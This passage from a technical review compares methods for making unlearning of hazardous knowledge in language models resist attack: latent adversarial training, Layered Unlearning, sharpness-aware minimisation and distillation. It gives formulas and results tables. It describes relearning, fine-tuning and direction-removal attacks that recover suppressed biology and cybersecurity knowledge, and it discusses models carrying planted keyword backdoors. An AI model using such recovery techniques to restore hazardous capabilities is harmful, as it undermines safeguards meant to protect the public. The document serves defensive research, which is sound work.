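LAT changes the activations directly. Activations are lists of ordinary numbers, so the adversary can use gradients to adjust them. A hostile prompt also has to work by changing activations, so a model that resists a wide range of such changes might resist prompts that nobody has thought of. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* used an untargeted version, in which the adversary makes the model worse at what it should be doing, so the developer doesn't need to know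 what the failure will look like.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses targeted LAT, in which the adversary optimises activations to produce a particular unwanted output. For unlearning, that output is the forget text. In experiments training Llama-3-8B to refuse harmful requests, untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

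Targeted LAT also takes fairly little computation. On Llama-2-7B, it took about nine times as much as plain refusal training, while R2D2, a method that searches for hostile prompts during training, took more than 6,500 times as much.

### The inner search

To see where the adversary acts, split the model at one layer. The first part, $f$, turns a text into activations, and the second part, $g$, turns the activations into probabilities for the next token. The adversary adds a vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ between the two. For a forget-set text with tokens $t_1, t_2, \ldots$, it solves

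$$\boldsymbol{\delta}^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert \boldsymbol{\delta} \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \; -\sum_{j} \log P\big(t_j \mid g(f(t_{<j}) + \boldsymbol{\delta})\big)$$

where $t_{<j}$ is the text before token $j$, and the norm bound $\epsilon$ is the greatest length that $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ may have. The sum is the usual training loss of a language model. It is low when the model gives a high probability to each token that actually comes next, so the search finds the permitted change that best restores the hazardous passage.

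Sheshadri and colleagues run the search by projected gradient descent, which repeats two steps. It first moves $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Then, if $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is longer than $\epsilon$, it shrinks $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to length $\epsilon$ while keeping its direction. For example, if $\epsilon$ is 2 and the first step moves $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to (3, 4), which has length 5, the second shrinks $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to (1.2, 1.6).

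LAT optimises its perturbations, which makes them very different from the random noise in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. In Zephyr's 4,096-dimensional activations, a random vector typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, while an optimised vector of the same length can lie entirely along the direction that matters most.

### The outer update

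Once the search has found $\boldsymbol{\delta}^{*}$, training holds it fixed and updates the weights with RMU's own loss. The perturbation appears only in the forget term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU-LAT}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) + \boldsymbol{\delta}^{*} - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

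The activation must now land on $c\,\mathbf{u}$ even after the adversary has moved it. The adversary searches for a new perturbation for each batch, and the finished model contains none of them. Sheshadri and colleagues kept Li and colleagues' settings for Zephyr-7B, with a steering coefficient $c$ of 6.5 and a retain weight $\alpha$ of 1200, and again used Wikitext as the retain set.

They tried several combinations of layers and got the best results by perturbing the activations immediately before the target layer. (The formula, which follows the paper's appendix, adds $\boldsymbol{\delta}^{*}$ at the target layer itself.) In their other experiments, perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and they settled on four spread evenly through the network. RMU differs because its loss depends only on the activations at the target layer. An adversary at a later layer,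 such as layer 20, might well bring back the hazardous text, but it would not change the forget term, so the model could not learn to resist it. A perturbation just before the target layer does affect the loss, and it has little chance to fade before it gets there.

One reason to perturb only forget text is that retain text contains nothing hazardous for the adversary to bring back. Perturbing retain text would also unbalance the loss. With $\alpha$ at 1200, a perturbation of length 1 would initially add about 1,200 to the retain term, while the forget term starts at only about 42. Training would then mostly reduce the perturbation's effect on ordinary text.

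### Choosing the bound

RMU-LAT is almost the same as RMU when $\epsilon$ is very small. With a very large $\epsilon$, the adversary can overwrite the activations and could supply the hazardous text itself, much as a long enough prompt can contain an answer key. The model would then be learning to resist information that its weights might not hold.

No formula gives the right value between these extremes. Sheshadri and colleagues tried a range of bounds in every experiment and picked the one that worked best. They report that the perturbation size and the choice of layers and dataset all affected the results, and that LAT can be difficult to tune.

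The bound also limits what a successful run can prove. A direction-removal test has no such bound and removes the whole junk vector from the activations, however long it is. If that vector is longer than $\epsilon$, the test makes a larger change than any the model was trained on.

### What the model can learn from the adversary

A small rearrangement of the forget term shows how the adversary could affect the model:

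$$\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) + \boldsymbol{\delta}^{*} - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2 = \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - (c\,\mathbf{u} - \boldsymbol{\delta}^{*})\rVert_2^2$$

The adversary in effect moves RMU's target from $c\,\mathbf{u}$ to $c\,\mathbf{u} - \boldsymbol{\delta}^{*}$, and the consequences depend on where $\boldsymbol{\delta}^{*}$ points.

Suppose the adversary uses its full bound to cancel the junk, so that $\boldsymbol{\delta}^{*} = -\epsilon\,\mathbf{u}$. The new target is $(c + \epsilon)\,\mathbf{u}$, a longer version of the old one. With $c$ at 6.5 and a hypothetical bound of 2, the model would learn to produce junk of length 8.5, which the adversary could reduce only to the 6.5 that the loss targets. Training would have defeated this adversary without changing the underlying knowledge, and a direction-removal test would still remove all 8.5.

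If the adversary strengthens the part of the activation that carries the hazardous knowledge, the new target contains that part with its sign reversed, so the model has to learn to cancel that signal. This would come much closer to removing the knowledge.

Real perturbations probably both strengthen the signal and cancel the junk. Early in training there is little junk to cancel, so strengthening the signal is the obvious way to lower the loss. Later, the junk is the main obstacle to predicting the text, so cancelling it is probably a better use of a limited budget. A longer junk vector is also easier for the model to learn, because it can be the same for every text, while the signal varies between texts. RMU-LAT may therefore act partly like RMU with a larger steering coefficient. This argument is simplified, because a perturbation that enters before the target layer also passes through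 that layer's attention and MLP, which could respond in more complicated ways.

### What the first test found

Sheshadri and colleagues trained three copies each of RMU and RMU-LAT from Zephyr-7B, with different random seeds. For the relearning attack, they drew one random batch of two forget-set texts, trained each model on it for up to 20 steps, and took the highest of its scores at steps 5, 10 and 20. The table gives average accuracy, with standard errors for the WMDP scores. AGIEval is built from exams written for people, such as college admission tests. The last two rows for each subject are calculated from the published averages.

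| | Original | RMU | RMU-LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.9% | 59.2% | 58.0% |
| AGIEval | 39.5% | 35.8% | 33.7% |
| Biology after unlearning | 62.5% | 31.9% ± 2.7 | 25.0% ± 0.8 |
| Biology after relearning | – | 50.3% ± 5.8 | 43.0% ± 7.4 |
| Biology points regained | – | 18.4 | 18.0 |
| Biology recovery fraction | – | 60% | 48% |
| Cybersecurity after unlearning | 43.2% | 28.4% ± 0.8 | 24.4% ± 0.8 |
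| Cybersecurity after relearning | – | 35.0% ± 1.2 | 31.0% ± 2.0 |
| Cybersecurity points regained | – | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Cybersecurity recovery fraction | – | 45% | 35% |

Adding the adversary lowered the MMLU score by 1.2 points and the AGIEval score by 2.1. The MMLU drop is small, but it is larger than the 0.7-point drop from RMU alone.

### Points regained and recovery fraction

In cybersecurity, both models regained 6.6 points, yet their recovery fractions differ by ten percentage points:

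$$R_{\text{RMU}} = \frac{0.350 - 0.284}{0.432 - 0.284} = \frac{0.066}{0.148} \approx 45\%$$

$$R_{\text{RMU-LAT}} = \frac{0.310 - 0.244}{0.432 - 0.244} = \frac{0.066}{0.188} \approx 35\%$$

The numerators are identical. RMU-LAT has the lower fraction only because it started four points lower, which makes its denominator larger. Biology follows the same pattern:

$$R_{\text{RMU}} = \frac{0.503 - 0.319}{0.625 - 0.319} = \frac{0.184}{0.306} \approx 60\%$$

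$$R_{\text{RMU-LAT}} = \frac{0.430 - 0.250}{0.625 - 0.250} = \frac{0.180}{0.375} = 48\%$$

RMU-LAT's lead over RMU was therefore about the same after the attack as before it. The lead went from 6.9 to 7.3 points on biology and stayed at 4.0 points on cybersecurity. A developer would still prefer RMU-LAT because it scores lower after the attack. But if LAT made RMU more resistant to relearning, the attack should raise scores less, and 20 steps raised them about as much with adversarial training as without it.

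The extra knowledge that RMU-LAT suppressed may be permanently gone, or the attack may have stopped too soon to recover it. Scores from the first 20 steps are consistent with either explanation. RMU-LAT started at about the level of guessing, where further unlearning no longer lowers the score, so the score may have understated how hard its knowledge was to recover. If so, the added difficulty did not noticeably slow the attack.

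A fairer comparison would use a plain RMU model whose scores before the attack match those of RMU-LAT. Such a model should be possible, since Dang and colleagues' Adaptive RMU lowered both scores to about the level of guessing without using an adversary. If the matched model then regained more points than RMU-LAT, the difference could be attributed to the adversary.

After relearning, the biology scores differ by 7.3 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 9.4, so three more seeds could easily reverse the order. The cybersecurity difference of 4.0 points, with a standard error of about 2.3, is suggestive at best. RMU-LAT's lower scores before the attack are better established, with standard errors of about 2.8 points for the biology difference and 1.1 for the cybersecurity difference.

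### The pooled headline

Sheshadri and colleagues report that relearning closed an average of 74.7% of the gap to the original model after unlearning without LAT, and 59.9% after unlearning with it. These averages combine RMU with a version of gradient ascent, and the result is weaker when the recovery fractions are calculated for RMU alone.

| | Without LAT | With LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, biology | 102% | 80% |
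| Gradient ascent, cybersecurity | 92% | 76% |
| RMU, biology | 60% | 48% |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 45% | 35% |

For RMU alone, LAT lowered the average from 52% to 42% (about 11 points before rounding), and for gradient ascent it lowered the average by about 19 points. It also raised gradient ascent's MMLU score from 48.0% to 56.6% but lowered RMU's. LAT therefore helped gradient ascent, the weaker method, considerably more. Even for gradient ascent, LAT looks better when measured by the fraction regained than by the points regained, which rose on biology from 25.6 without LAT to 28.5 with it.

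### Does LAT remove circuitry?

Sheshadri and colleagues proposed the targeted version of LAT in the hope that it would remove the neural circuitry behind harmful behaviour (the parts of the network that work together to produce it), rather than only suppress the behaviour. They write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" this hypothesis, and they leave the analysis of mechanisms to later work.

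The evidence that LAT helps comes mainly from attacks that the training did not include. One experiment used five models in which other researchers had planted a backdoor, so that a secret keyword triggered harmful answers. The models were trained to prefer harmless answers, without knowledge of the keyword, and a separate model rated the safety of their answers. For one of the five, the average safety score with the keyword present rose from −12.9 to −8.7 without LAT and to 2.7 with it. In another experiment, Llama-2-7B was trained to unlearn *Harry Potter* and then given summaries of the books in the prompt. The original model scored 0.575 on a measure of familiarity with the books, while the unlearned model scored 0.116 without LAT and 0.039 with it.

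These results are evidence that the benefits of LAT extend beyond the perturbations used in training. They do not show that the circuitry is gone, because sufficiently broad suppression would do equally well on both tests. A model can stop responding to a keyword, or stop producing information about a book, and still have the old behaviour in its weights.

The relearning results are more direct evidence, and they are mostly unfavourable for RMU-LAT. It regained 18 points on biology after training on only two texts, so its weights must still have held most of that knowledge, though what happened to the rest is unknown. The attack was also mild. It recovered 60% of the biology accuracy that plain RMU had lost, while Łucki and colleagues recovered 94% from the released RMU model with five forget-set texts. A stronger attack might therefore recover more from RMU-LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues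 call relearning surprisingly easy in all their experiments and see much room for improvement.

### Looking inside a LAT model

A direction-removal test on RMU-LAT would show whether the adversary mostly made the junk in the activations larger or also weakened the signal beneath it. If accuracy returned to near its original level, the adversary would have done little more than hide the knowledge better. The analysis in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* and the tests by Łucki and colleagues cover only plain RMU. A direction-removal test on RMU-LAT would need no new training, because the RMU-LAT version of Zephyr is available in LLM-LAT's *WMDP Unlearning* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

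The closest available evidence concerns refusal. In the blog post *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation*, three research fellows on an Apart Research programme compared the standard Llama-2-7B-chat with two versions they had trained, one against perturbations of the token embeddings and one with untargeted LAT at layer 4. They calculated each model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They then blocked that direction throughout the model and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused.

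LAT made refusal easier to capture in a single direction, the opposite of what they had expected. The first direction accounted for more than half of the variation in the LAT model's activation differences, compared with 44% for the standard model and 49% for the model with perturbed inputs. After they blocked each model's own direction, the LAT model refused 16.9% of the requests, the standard model 20.4% and the model with perturbed inputs 38.1%.

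The LAT model did worse than the standard model by only 18 requests, which could be chance. In another comparison, the fellows blocked the same direction in all three models, and the LAT model refused the most requests. But a tester with the weights can calculate the model's own direction, so the first comparison is more relevant to open models.

The post is only indirect evidence about RMU-LAT, since it studied refusal and used an adversary with no specific target. It is still somewhat relevant because RMU resembles refusal in how it responds to hazardous concepts. At the least, the result is a reason not to assume that training against an adversary in the activations will spread a defence over many directions and so protect it from direction removal.

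### Later work and the limits of the adversary

Two later methods built on RMU do not rely on an adversary in the activations. Xiao and colleagues changed which directions count in the loss, and *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) divided the forget set into parts and unlearned them in stages. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tests RMU-LAT along with other unlearning methods.

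LAT's adversary also differs from an attacker who fine-tunes the model, the most important threat once the weights are public. The adversary makes a bounded change to the activations at one layer, for one text at a time. Fine-tuning can change the weights of every layer, and those changes apply to every prompt. A small amount of fine-tuning may shift the activations only slightly, in which case LAT could offer some protection, but a longer attack can shift them by more than $\epsilon$. Other methods therefore let the adversary change the weights during training.

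## Does training against relearning itself help?

Two methods aim to make an unlearned model resist fine-tuning that would restore the removed knowledge. Layered Unlearning removes the knowledge in stages, so that relearning one part should not bring back the rest. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains the model towards weights that stay unlearned after any small change. Both can be combined with RMU, but they protect it less than they protect methods that act on the model's output. Layered Unlearning mostly changes which facts an attacker can recover from an RMU model. An RMU model trained with SAM still regained about four fifths of its lost biology accuracy after fine-tuning on 20 forget-set texts.

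### Unlearning in stages

Deeb and Roger found that retraining a model on some forgotten facts revives others. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* suggests that this happens because a single mechanism, which it calls an inhibitor, suppresses the whole forget set, so retraining on any part of the set switches the inhibitor off and brings everything back. RMU's junk vector fits this description well. The paper proposes building several inhibitors that cover different parts of the forget set.

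The developer splits the forget set at random into $k$ parts, called folds, and runs an ordinary unlearning method $U$, such as RMU, $k$ times. Stage $i$ produces the weights

$$\theta_i = U\big(\theta_{i-1},\; F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_i,\; R \cup F_{i+1} \cup \dots \cup F_k\big)$$

where the second argument is the text to forget, the third is the text to retain, and $R$ is the usual retain set. Each stage adds one fold to the text to forget, and the folds still waiting their turn serve as extra retain data.

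Suppose fold A contains the year Pac-Man was released and fold B contains the year Juan Carlos became King of Spain. In the first stage, the model has to forget the Pac-Man date and remember the Juan Carlos date. An inhibitor that suppressed every date would fail, so training has to build one that acts only on fold A. In the second stage, the model has to forget both folds, and training may add either an inhibitor for fold B alone or one that covers both.

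If an attacker now retrains the model on fold B, this switches off whatever the second stage added, but the first inhibitor still suppresses Pac-Man. If the attacker retrains on fold A instead, the retraining must switch off every inhibitor that acts on A. If the second inhibitor covered both folds, Juan Carlos then comes back too. Relearning a later fold should therefore leave earlier folds suppressed, but relearning an earlier fold may well bring back the later ones.

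In a toy classifier that sorts points on a plane, relearning B after ordinary unlearning restored accuracy on A to 93%. After layered unlearning, relearning B restored accuracy on A to only 30%, while relearning A still restored accuracy on B to 96%.

By this account, even if Layered Unlearning worked perfectly, the facts would stay in the weights, with at least one inhibitor suppressing each one. The method is therefore an attempt to hide knowledge better, and it could pass Deeb and Roger's test with the facts still there.

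### What the RMU version protects

The paper applied the two-fold version to Zephyr-7B and 735 WMDP questions. In each attack, it fine-tuned the model on one fold, using either the multiple-choice questions or the corresponding text (the corpus), and tested it on the other fold's questions. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack.

| Attacker trains on | Model answers | Training data | RMU | Layered RMU | Recovery rate |
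|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | Questions | 26% → 45% | 21% → 30% | 0.26 |
| B | A | Corpus | 26% → 51% | 21% → 41% | 0.66 |
| A | B | Questions | 29% → 45% | 28% → 43% | 0.95 |
| A | B | Corpus | 29% → 48% | 28% → 53% | 1.35 |

The recovery rate in the last column is neither the recovery fraction nor Deeb and Roger's measure of the same name. It compares the layered model's gain with plain RMU's gain under the same attack:

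$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{layered RMU after} - \text{layered RMU before}}{\text{RMU after} - \text{RMU before}}$$

A rate of 0.26 therefore means that the attack restored about a quarter as many points on fold A in the layered model as in plain RMU, not that 26% of the lost knowledge came back. A rate above 1 means that the layered model regained more than plain RMU. When the attacker trained on fold A's corpus, the layered model regained 25 points on fold B and plain RMU regained 19, so layering made fold B easier to recover.

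The rate of 0.26 also depends on how the paper treats scores below chance. The layered model started at 21% on fold A, and the paper counts any score below the 25% expected from guessing as 25%. The first row is then (0.30 − 0.25) / (0.45 − 0.26) = 0.26. With the actual starting score, it would be 0.47. The paper's choice is reasonable for measuring what an attacker gains, since a rise from 21% to 25% is of no use to anyone, but it hides some of the change in the model.

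In the three-fold version, layered RMU scored 15% on fold A, which has about 245 questions. Like the low probabilities Kaleem measured, a score this far below chance suggests that the answers are still in the weights, unless the model favours an answer letter that is right less often.

The comparison was also uneven because the paper's team trained and tuned the layered model themselves but used the plain RMU model that Li and colleagues had released. They also trained a fairer pair of models, with and without layering, in which each fold had its own random vector. In the two-fold test, this pair's rates for recovering A from B were weaker, at 0.43 with questions and 0.82 with the corpus. With three folds, this pair showed stronger protection of earlier folds than the first pair. Separate random vectors did little without layering, as relearning B from the corpus raised accuracy on A to 53%,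 compared with 51% for plain RMU.

### Corpus text and SimNPO

Training on the corpus was a stronger attack on RMU than training on questions in nearly every comparison, and the difference was larger for layered RMU. With three folds, corpus training left plain RMU's accuracy after the attack about 5 points higher on average. For layered RMU, accuracy was about 10 points higher when the attacker trained on a later fold and tried to recover an earlier one. The paper suggests that raw text restores the model's internal representations more directly, which would matter most for a method like RMU that works by disturbing them.

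The paper also applied layering to SimNPO, a simplified version of negative preference optimisation (NPO) that acts on the model's output. The next table shows accuracy averaged from the published scores for the six attacks in which the attacker trained on one of three folds and tried to recover another.

| Method | After training on questions | After training on the corpus | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
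| RMU | 42.5% | 47.3% | 57% |
| Layered RMU | 38.5% | 46.5% | 57% |
| SimNPO | 50.8% | 50.5% | 57% |
| Layered SimNPO | 41.8% | 41.7% | 55% |

Against corpus training, layering lowered RMU's average by less than one point, because the first fold became harder to recover but the last became easier, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Layering lowered SimNPO's average by about nine points with either kind of data, but also lowered its MMLU score by two points. It protected SimNPO in both directions, with all twelve recovery rates below 1. A developer worried about corpus training would do better with layered SimNPO than with layered RMU.

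RMU did better on a different set of facts, the dates of twentieth-century events. Layering protected every fold of these facts to some degree, with rates from 0 to 0.81, and corpus training was often no stronger than training on questions. Layered RMU therefore does not always produce the one-way barrier, though the barrier appeared on the hazardous topics that RMU was built for.

In all of these attacks, the attacker had one or more complete folds and nothing from the others. A real attacker who collects texts on a subject would probably have some from every fold, because the developer assigned the texts to folds at random. Training on even part of fold A might switch off the inhibitor that protects the rest of that fold, since nothing separates the facts within it. A developer could reduce this risk by choosing the folds deliberately and putting the rarest and most dangerous material first.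 In the toy experiments, it was harder to revive one fold by training on another when the folds were made of well-separated clusters.

The attacks also used a single learning rate and batch size. These settings were enough to break the plain versions of both methods, but Deeb and Roger had to try a wider range of settings before they broke a defence designed to resist fine-tuning. Using more folds is also difficult, because the model has to distinguish every pair of folds, and ten folds make 45 pairs. The developer also has to tune each stage by hand.

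### Weights that tolerate small changes

SAM takes a more direct approach to fine-tuning. Its adversary perturbs the weights, not the activations as in latent adversarial training (LAT). Other researchers had designed SAM to help models generalise. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied it to the forget loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert_2 \le \rho}\; \ell_f(\theta + \boldsymbol{\delta}) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

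Here $\ell_f$ is the forget loss, which is low when the model has unlearned, $\ell_r$ is the retain loss, and $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts. The adversary picks the weight change $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, of length at most $\rho$, that most undoes the unlearning. Training looks for weights that keep the forget loss low even after that change.

Finding the worst change exactly would be slow, so SAM treats the loss as a straight slope near the current weights. The worst change is then a step of length $\rho$ up the slope, and the loss after it is approximately

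$$\ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\ell_f(\theta)\rVert_2$$

For example, suppose two sets of weights both have a forget loss of 1, but the gradient has length 50 for the first and 5 for the second. With $\rho = 0.01$, the value Fan and colleagues used, the worst-case losses are 1.5 and 1.05. The second set is therefore better under SAM's objective, although the two are equal under ordinary training.

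Each training step computes the gradient of the forget loss twice. The first gradient determines the adversary's perturbation of the weights. The optimiser then uses the second, computed at the perturbed weights, to update the original weights, so the finished model contains no perturbation. Results depend on $\rho$, as they do on the bound in LAT. In tests on unlearning the *Harry Potter* books with NPO, a $\rho$ of 0.001 gave little protection, while 0.1 interfered with training and made the model retain less.

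### What SAM does for RMU

Fan and colleagues unlearned biology in Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the models on small random samples of the forget set and averaged the results over five draws. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Biology, whereas the paper reports one minus accuracy. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Method | MMLU | Before attack | 20 texts, one pass | 20 texts, three passes | 60 texts, one pass |
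|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO + SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 41% | 55% |
| Gradient difference | 43% | 27% | 55% | 64% | 64% |
| Gradient difference + SAM | 46% | 28% | 35% | 47% | 56% |
| RMU | 57% | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU + SAM | 57% | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% |

Each pair of models started with nearly the same accuracy, so the later differences reflect resistance to the attack. After one pass over 20 texts, SAM lowered accuracy by 13 points for NPO and 20 for gradient difference, but by only 3 for RMU. If the original model scored 64.4%, as Łucki and colleagues measured for Zephyr, SAM lowered RMU's recovery fraction from 89% to 79%. In the longer attacks, the benefit for RMU was still only 4 or 5 points. The benefit for NPO did not last under every attack. With 60 texts, NPO with SAM regained about three quarters of the lost accuracy.

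Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's weak result to the fact that it trains only layers 5 to 7 of the model's 32, while an attacker can change all of them. They tried applying SAM's adversarial perturbation to the trained layers alone and to layers 1 to 7, and the model became more robust as the number of perturbed layers grew.

RMU's loss keeps this from extending to the rest of the network. As with LAT, perturbing a later layer cannot change the loss, so SAM would not perturb the weights there. Fine-tuning could still train layers 8 to 32 to recover the original signal from the junk, and no value of $\rho$ would make the model resist that. A forget loss calculated from the model's output, such as NPO's, depends on every layer and doesn't have this gap.

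SAM looks less effective overall in the longer attacks by Xiao and colleagues, who describe its benefits as limited, inconsistent and often accompanied by a loss of general ability.

### Attacks the training did not include

A participant in an online discussion of selective unlearning objected that training against an attack tends to leave a model weak against attacks that the training did not include. This would be serious for open weights, because attackers choose their method after the developer has finished. If the objection is right, methods that assume nothing about the attack, such as damaging the weights with random noise, have an advantage. A developer working on training against attacks replied that it had seemed fairly general in experiments, but had not checked this rigorously.

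A better argument for SAM is that its adversary covers every change to the weights shorter than $\rho$, whatever dataset produces it. Fine-tuning on any data starts with a small change, so weights that tolerate the worst small change should also tolerate the early steps of unforeseen attacks. But this argument applies only to attacks that stay close to the original weights and act through layers that affect the forget loss. In RMU, most of the network's layers don't affect that loss.

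The results for layered RMU support the objection. It looked well protected when the attacker relearned later folds from questions, but much less so when the attacker used the corpus. The results for layered SimNPO count against the objection, since questions and the corpus recovered almost the same amount. NPO with SAM also held up better than plain NPO after fine-tuning on news articles, maths problems and film reviews, all unrelated to the forget set. Adversarial prompts found by search, which leave the weights unchanged, substantially reduced plain NPO's effectiveness but didn't affect the version with SAM.

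*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares a lead author with the SAM study, provides the broadest comparison. It tested twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against relearning on the forget set, fine-tuning on three unrelated tasks, and adversarial prompts. Three of the methods included protection against fine-tuning: NPO with SAM, NPO with invariant risk minimisation (which trains for robustness across different datasets), and TAR (which simulates tampering attacks during training). All three resisted both kinds of fine-tuning, as well as adversarial prompts, better than methods without such protection. RMU-LAT, however, did not consistently improve on RMU.

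This is fairly good evidence against the strong form of the objection, with some reservations. Invariant risk minimisation had already used one of the three unrelated tasks, a set of maths problems, during unlearning, so that attack was not new. The relearning attack ran for only 100 steps. General damage to the model may also explain part of the resistance. On Fan and colleagues' benchmark, TAR was much worse than RMU at following instructions and solving maths problems. Their results also suggest that models trained with NPO and similar methods resist adversarial prompts partly because they write less coherent text.

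The same benchmark partly supports the objection. Among methods with no added protection, NPO resisted relearning on the forget set better than RMU, but RMU resisted unrelated fine-tuning better. A developer who tested only one kind of fine-tuning could therefore pick the wrong method. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), only 50 steps of training on 100 forget-set samples almost completely reversed unlearning by RMU and its variants.

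The most encouraging result for RMU itself comes from *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026), which adds a further training stage, called UMU, to a model that has already been through RMU. On WMDP with Llama-3.2-3B, UMU reduced recovery both after training on the forgotten material and after ordinary instruction training, with a small loss of retained knowledge and general ability. It also made the model better at learning a new task, which suggests that UMU does not work simply by making the model hard to train. However, the model with UMU scored lower on the forgotten material before any attack, so a fair test, as with RMU-LAT, would compare it with a plain RMU model that starts from the same score.

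## What does distillation into a fresh network leave behind?

The fixes covered so far keep most of the weights that learned the hazardous knowledge, but distillation discards them. The developer trains a new network (the student) on the outputs of an unlearned model (the teacher) and publishes only the student, hoping that it won't learn the knowledge suppressed in the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) found that this largely works in two small models built for the purpose. The students relearned the removed skill much more slowly than the teachers did, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. RMU made a comparatively poor teacher, probably because its outputs still revealed some of the suppressed knowledge. The extra training also took about as much compute as training the original model.

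### Two small models and a long attack

Lee and colleagues trained their own models from scratch, so they could also train data-filtered versions for comparison. Both sets of models have 14 layers and use a scaled-down version of the architecture of Gemma 2, Google's open model family.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 million | 300 million |
| Skill to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
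| Skill to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Training of the original model | 2 billion tokens, half in each language | 1,000 steps on all four operations and English text |
| Training of the data-filtered model | 1 billion tokens of English | 1,000 steps, with more English in place of multiplication and division |
| Relearning attack | 500 steps, about 8 million tokens of Korean | 500 steps, about 2 million tokens of multiplication, division and English |
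| Measure | Loss when predicting text | Accuracy |

They ran each attack at ten learning rates, from one millionth to one thousandth, and took the best score any run had reached at each point. These attacks are much larger than most in the field. The Korean attack covers about 4,000 passages, while Fan and colleagues' attacks on models trained with sharpness-aware minimisation used at most 60 texts.

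An attack this long can teach the skill from scratch. In the arithmetic test, even the data-filtered model reached about 50% on multiplication and division, so a high score after the attack doesn't show that a model had retained the skill. The evidence for retention is how much faster the model relearns than the data-filtered one. This comparison answers Feng and colleagues' objection that an attack may supply the answers it seems to recover, because the attack supplies the same answers to both models.

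### Identical outputs, different weights

Before distilling any unlearned model, Lee and colleagues tested what would happen if unlearning looked perfect from the outputs. They took the original model, which had both skills, and trained it to reproduce the data-filtered model's output probabilities on text from both domains. They call this oracle matching. The training lasted about as long as the original training, and the difference between the two models' outputs fell almost to zero. They then did the same with a randomly initialised network.

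Under the relearning attack, the original model recovered the missing skill quickly at every learning rate, while the randomly initialised network relearned it about as slowly as the data-filtered model did.

A network with two weights shows how this can happen. Let its output be $abx$ for an input $x$, and suppose the skill consists of answering 3 when $x$ is 1. One network has $a = 3$ and $b = 0$. It holds the number it needs, but a closed gate blocks it. Another has $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$. Both output 0 for every input, so no prompt can tell them apart. Now train each for one step on the correct answer, with squared error and a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1. The update to the gate is

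$$\Delta b = \eta\,a\,(3 - ab)$$

which is 0.9 for the network with $a = 3$ and 0.03 for the other. Their outputs become 2.7 and 0.003. The network that already held the number has nearly recovered the skill after a single step, and the other has barely begun.

Łucki and colleagues had objected on principle to judging unlearning by outputs alone, and oracle matching provides experimental evidence for their objection. After matching, the original model passed the strictest possible test of its outputs on these two kinds of text, but its weights kept most of what it needed to relearn. RMU fits the same pattern, except that it makes the model produce junk instead of blocking access to the knowledge.

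In a personal account, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee argues that networks don't store each skill in a separate place, so removing one means rebuilding much of the network, and no method that uses little compute is likely to remove knowledge robustly. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that training on outputs can leave the weights able to relearn the removed knowledge quickly. Several repairs to RMU instead act on the activations or filter the weight updates. Without any distillation, Xiao and colleagues' best model regained only 9% of its lost biology accuracy, though under a different attack.

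### Unlearn-and-Distill

In practice, a developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge has no data-filtered model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used an unlearned model as the teacher, in a method they call Unlearn-and-Distill:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method, such as RMU, to the trained model.
2. Create a network with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Run both networks on the original training text, and train the new one to match the unlearned model's probabilities for the next token.

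The loss in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_T(v \mid x_{<t})}{p_S(v \mid x_{<t})}\right]$$

Here $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary, $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The loss is zero only when the teacher and student assign every token the same probability. The formula does not use the token that comes next in the text, so the student learns Korean from a Korean passage only to the extent that the teacher's predictions still reflect knowledge of Korean.

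Lee and colleagues used RMU, gradient difference and entropy maximisation to make the teachers. Entropy maximisation trains the model to give every token the same probability on forget text. With all three methods, in both settings, the student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and in some cases its relearning curve came close to that of the data-filtered model.

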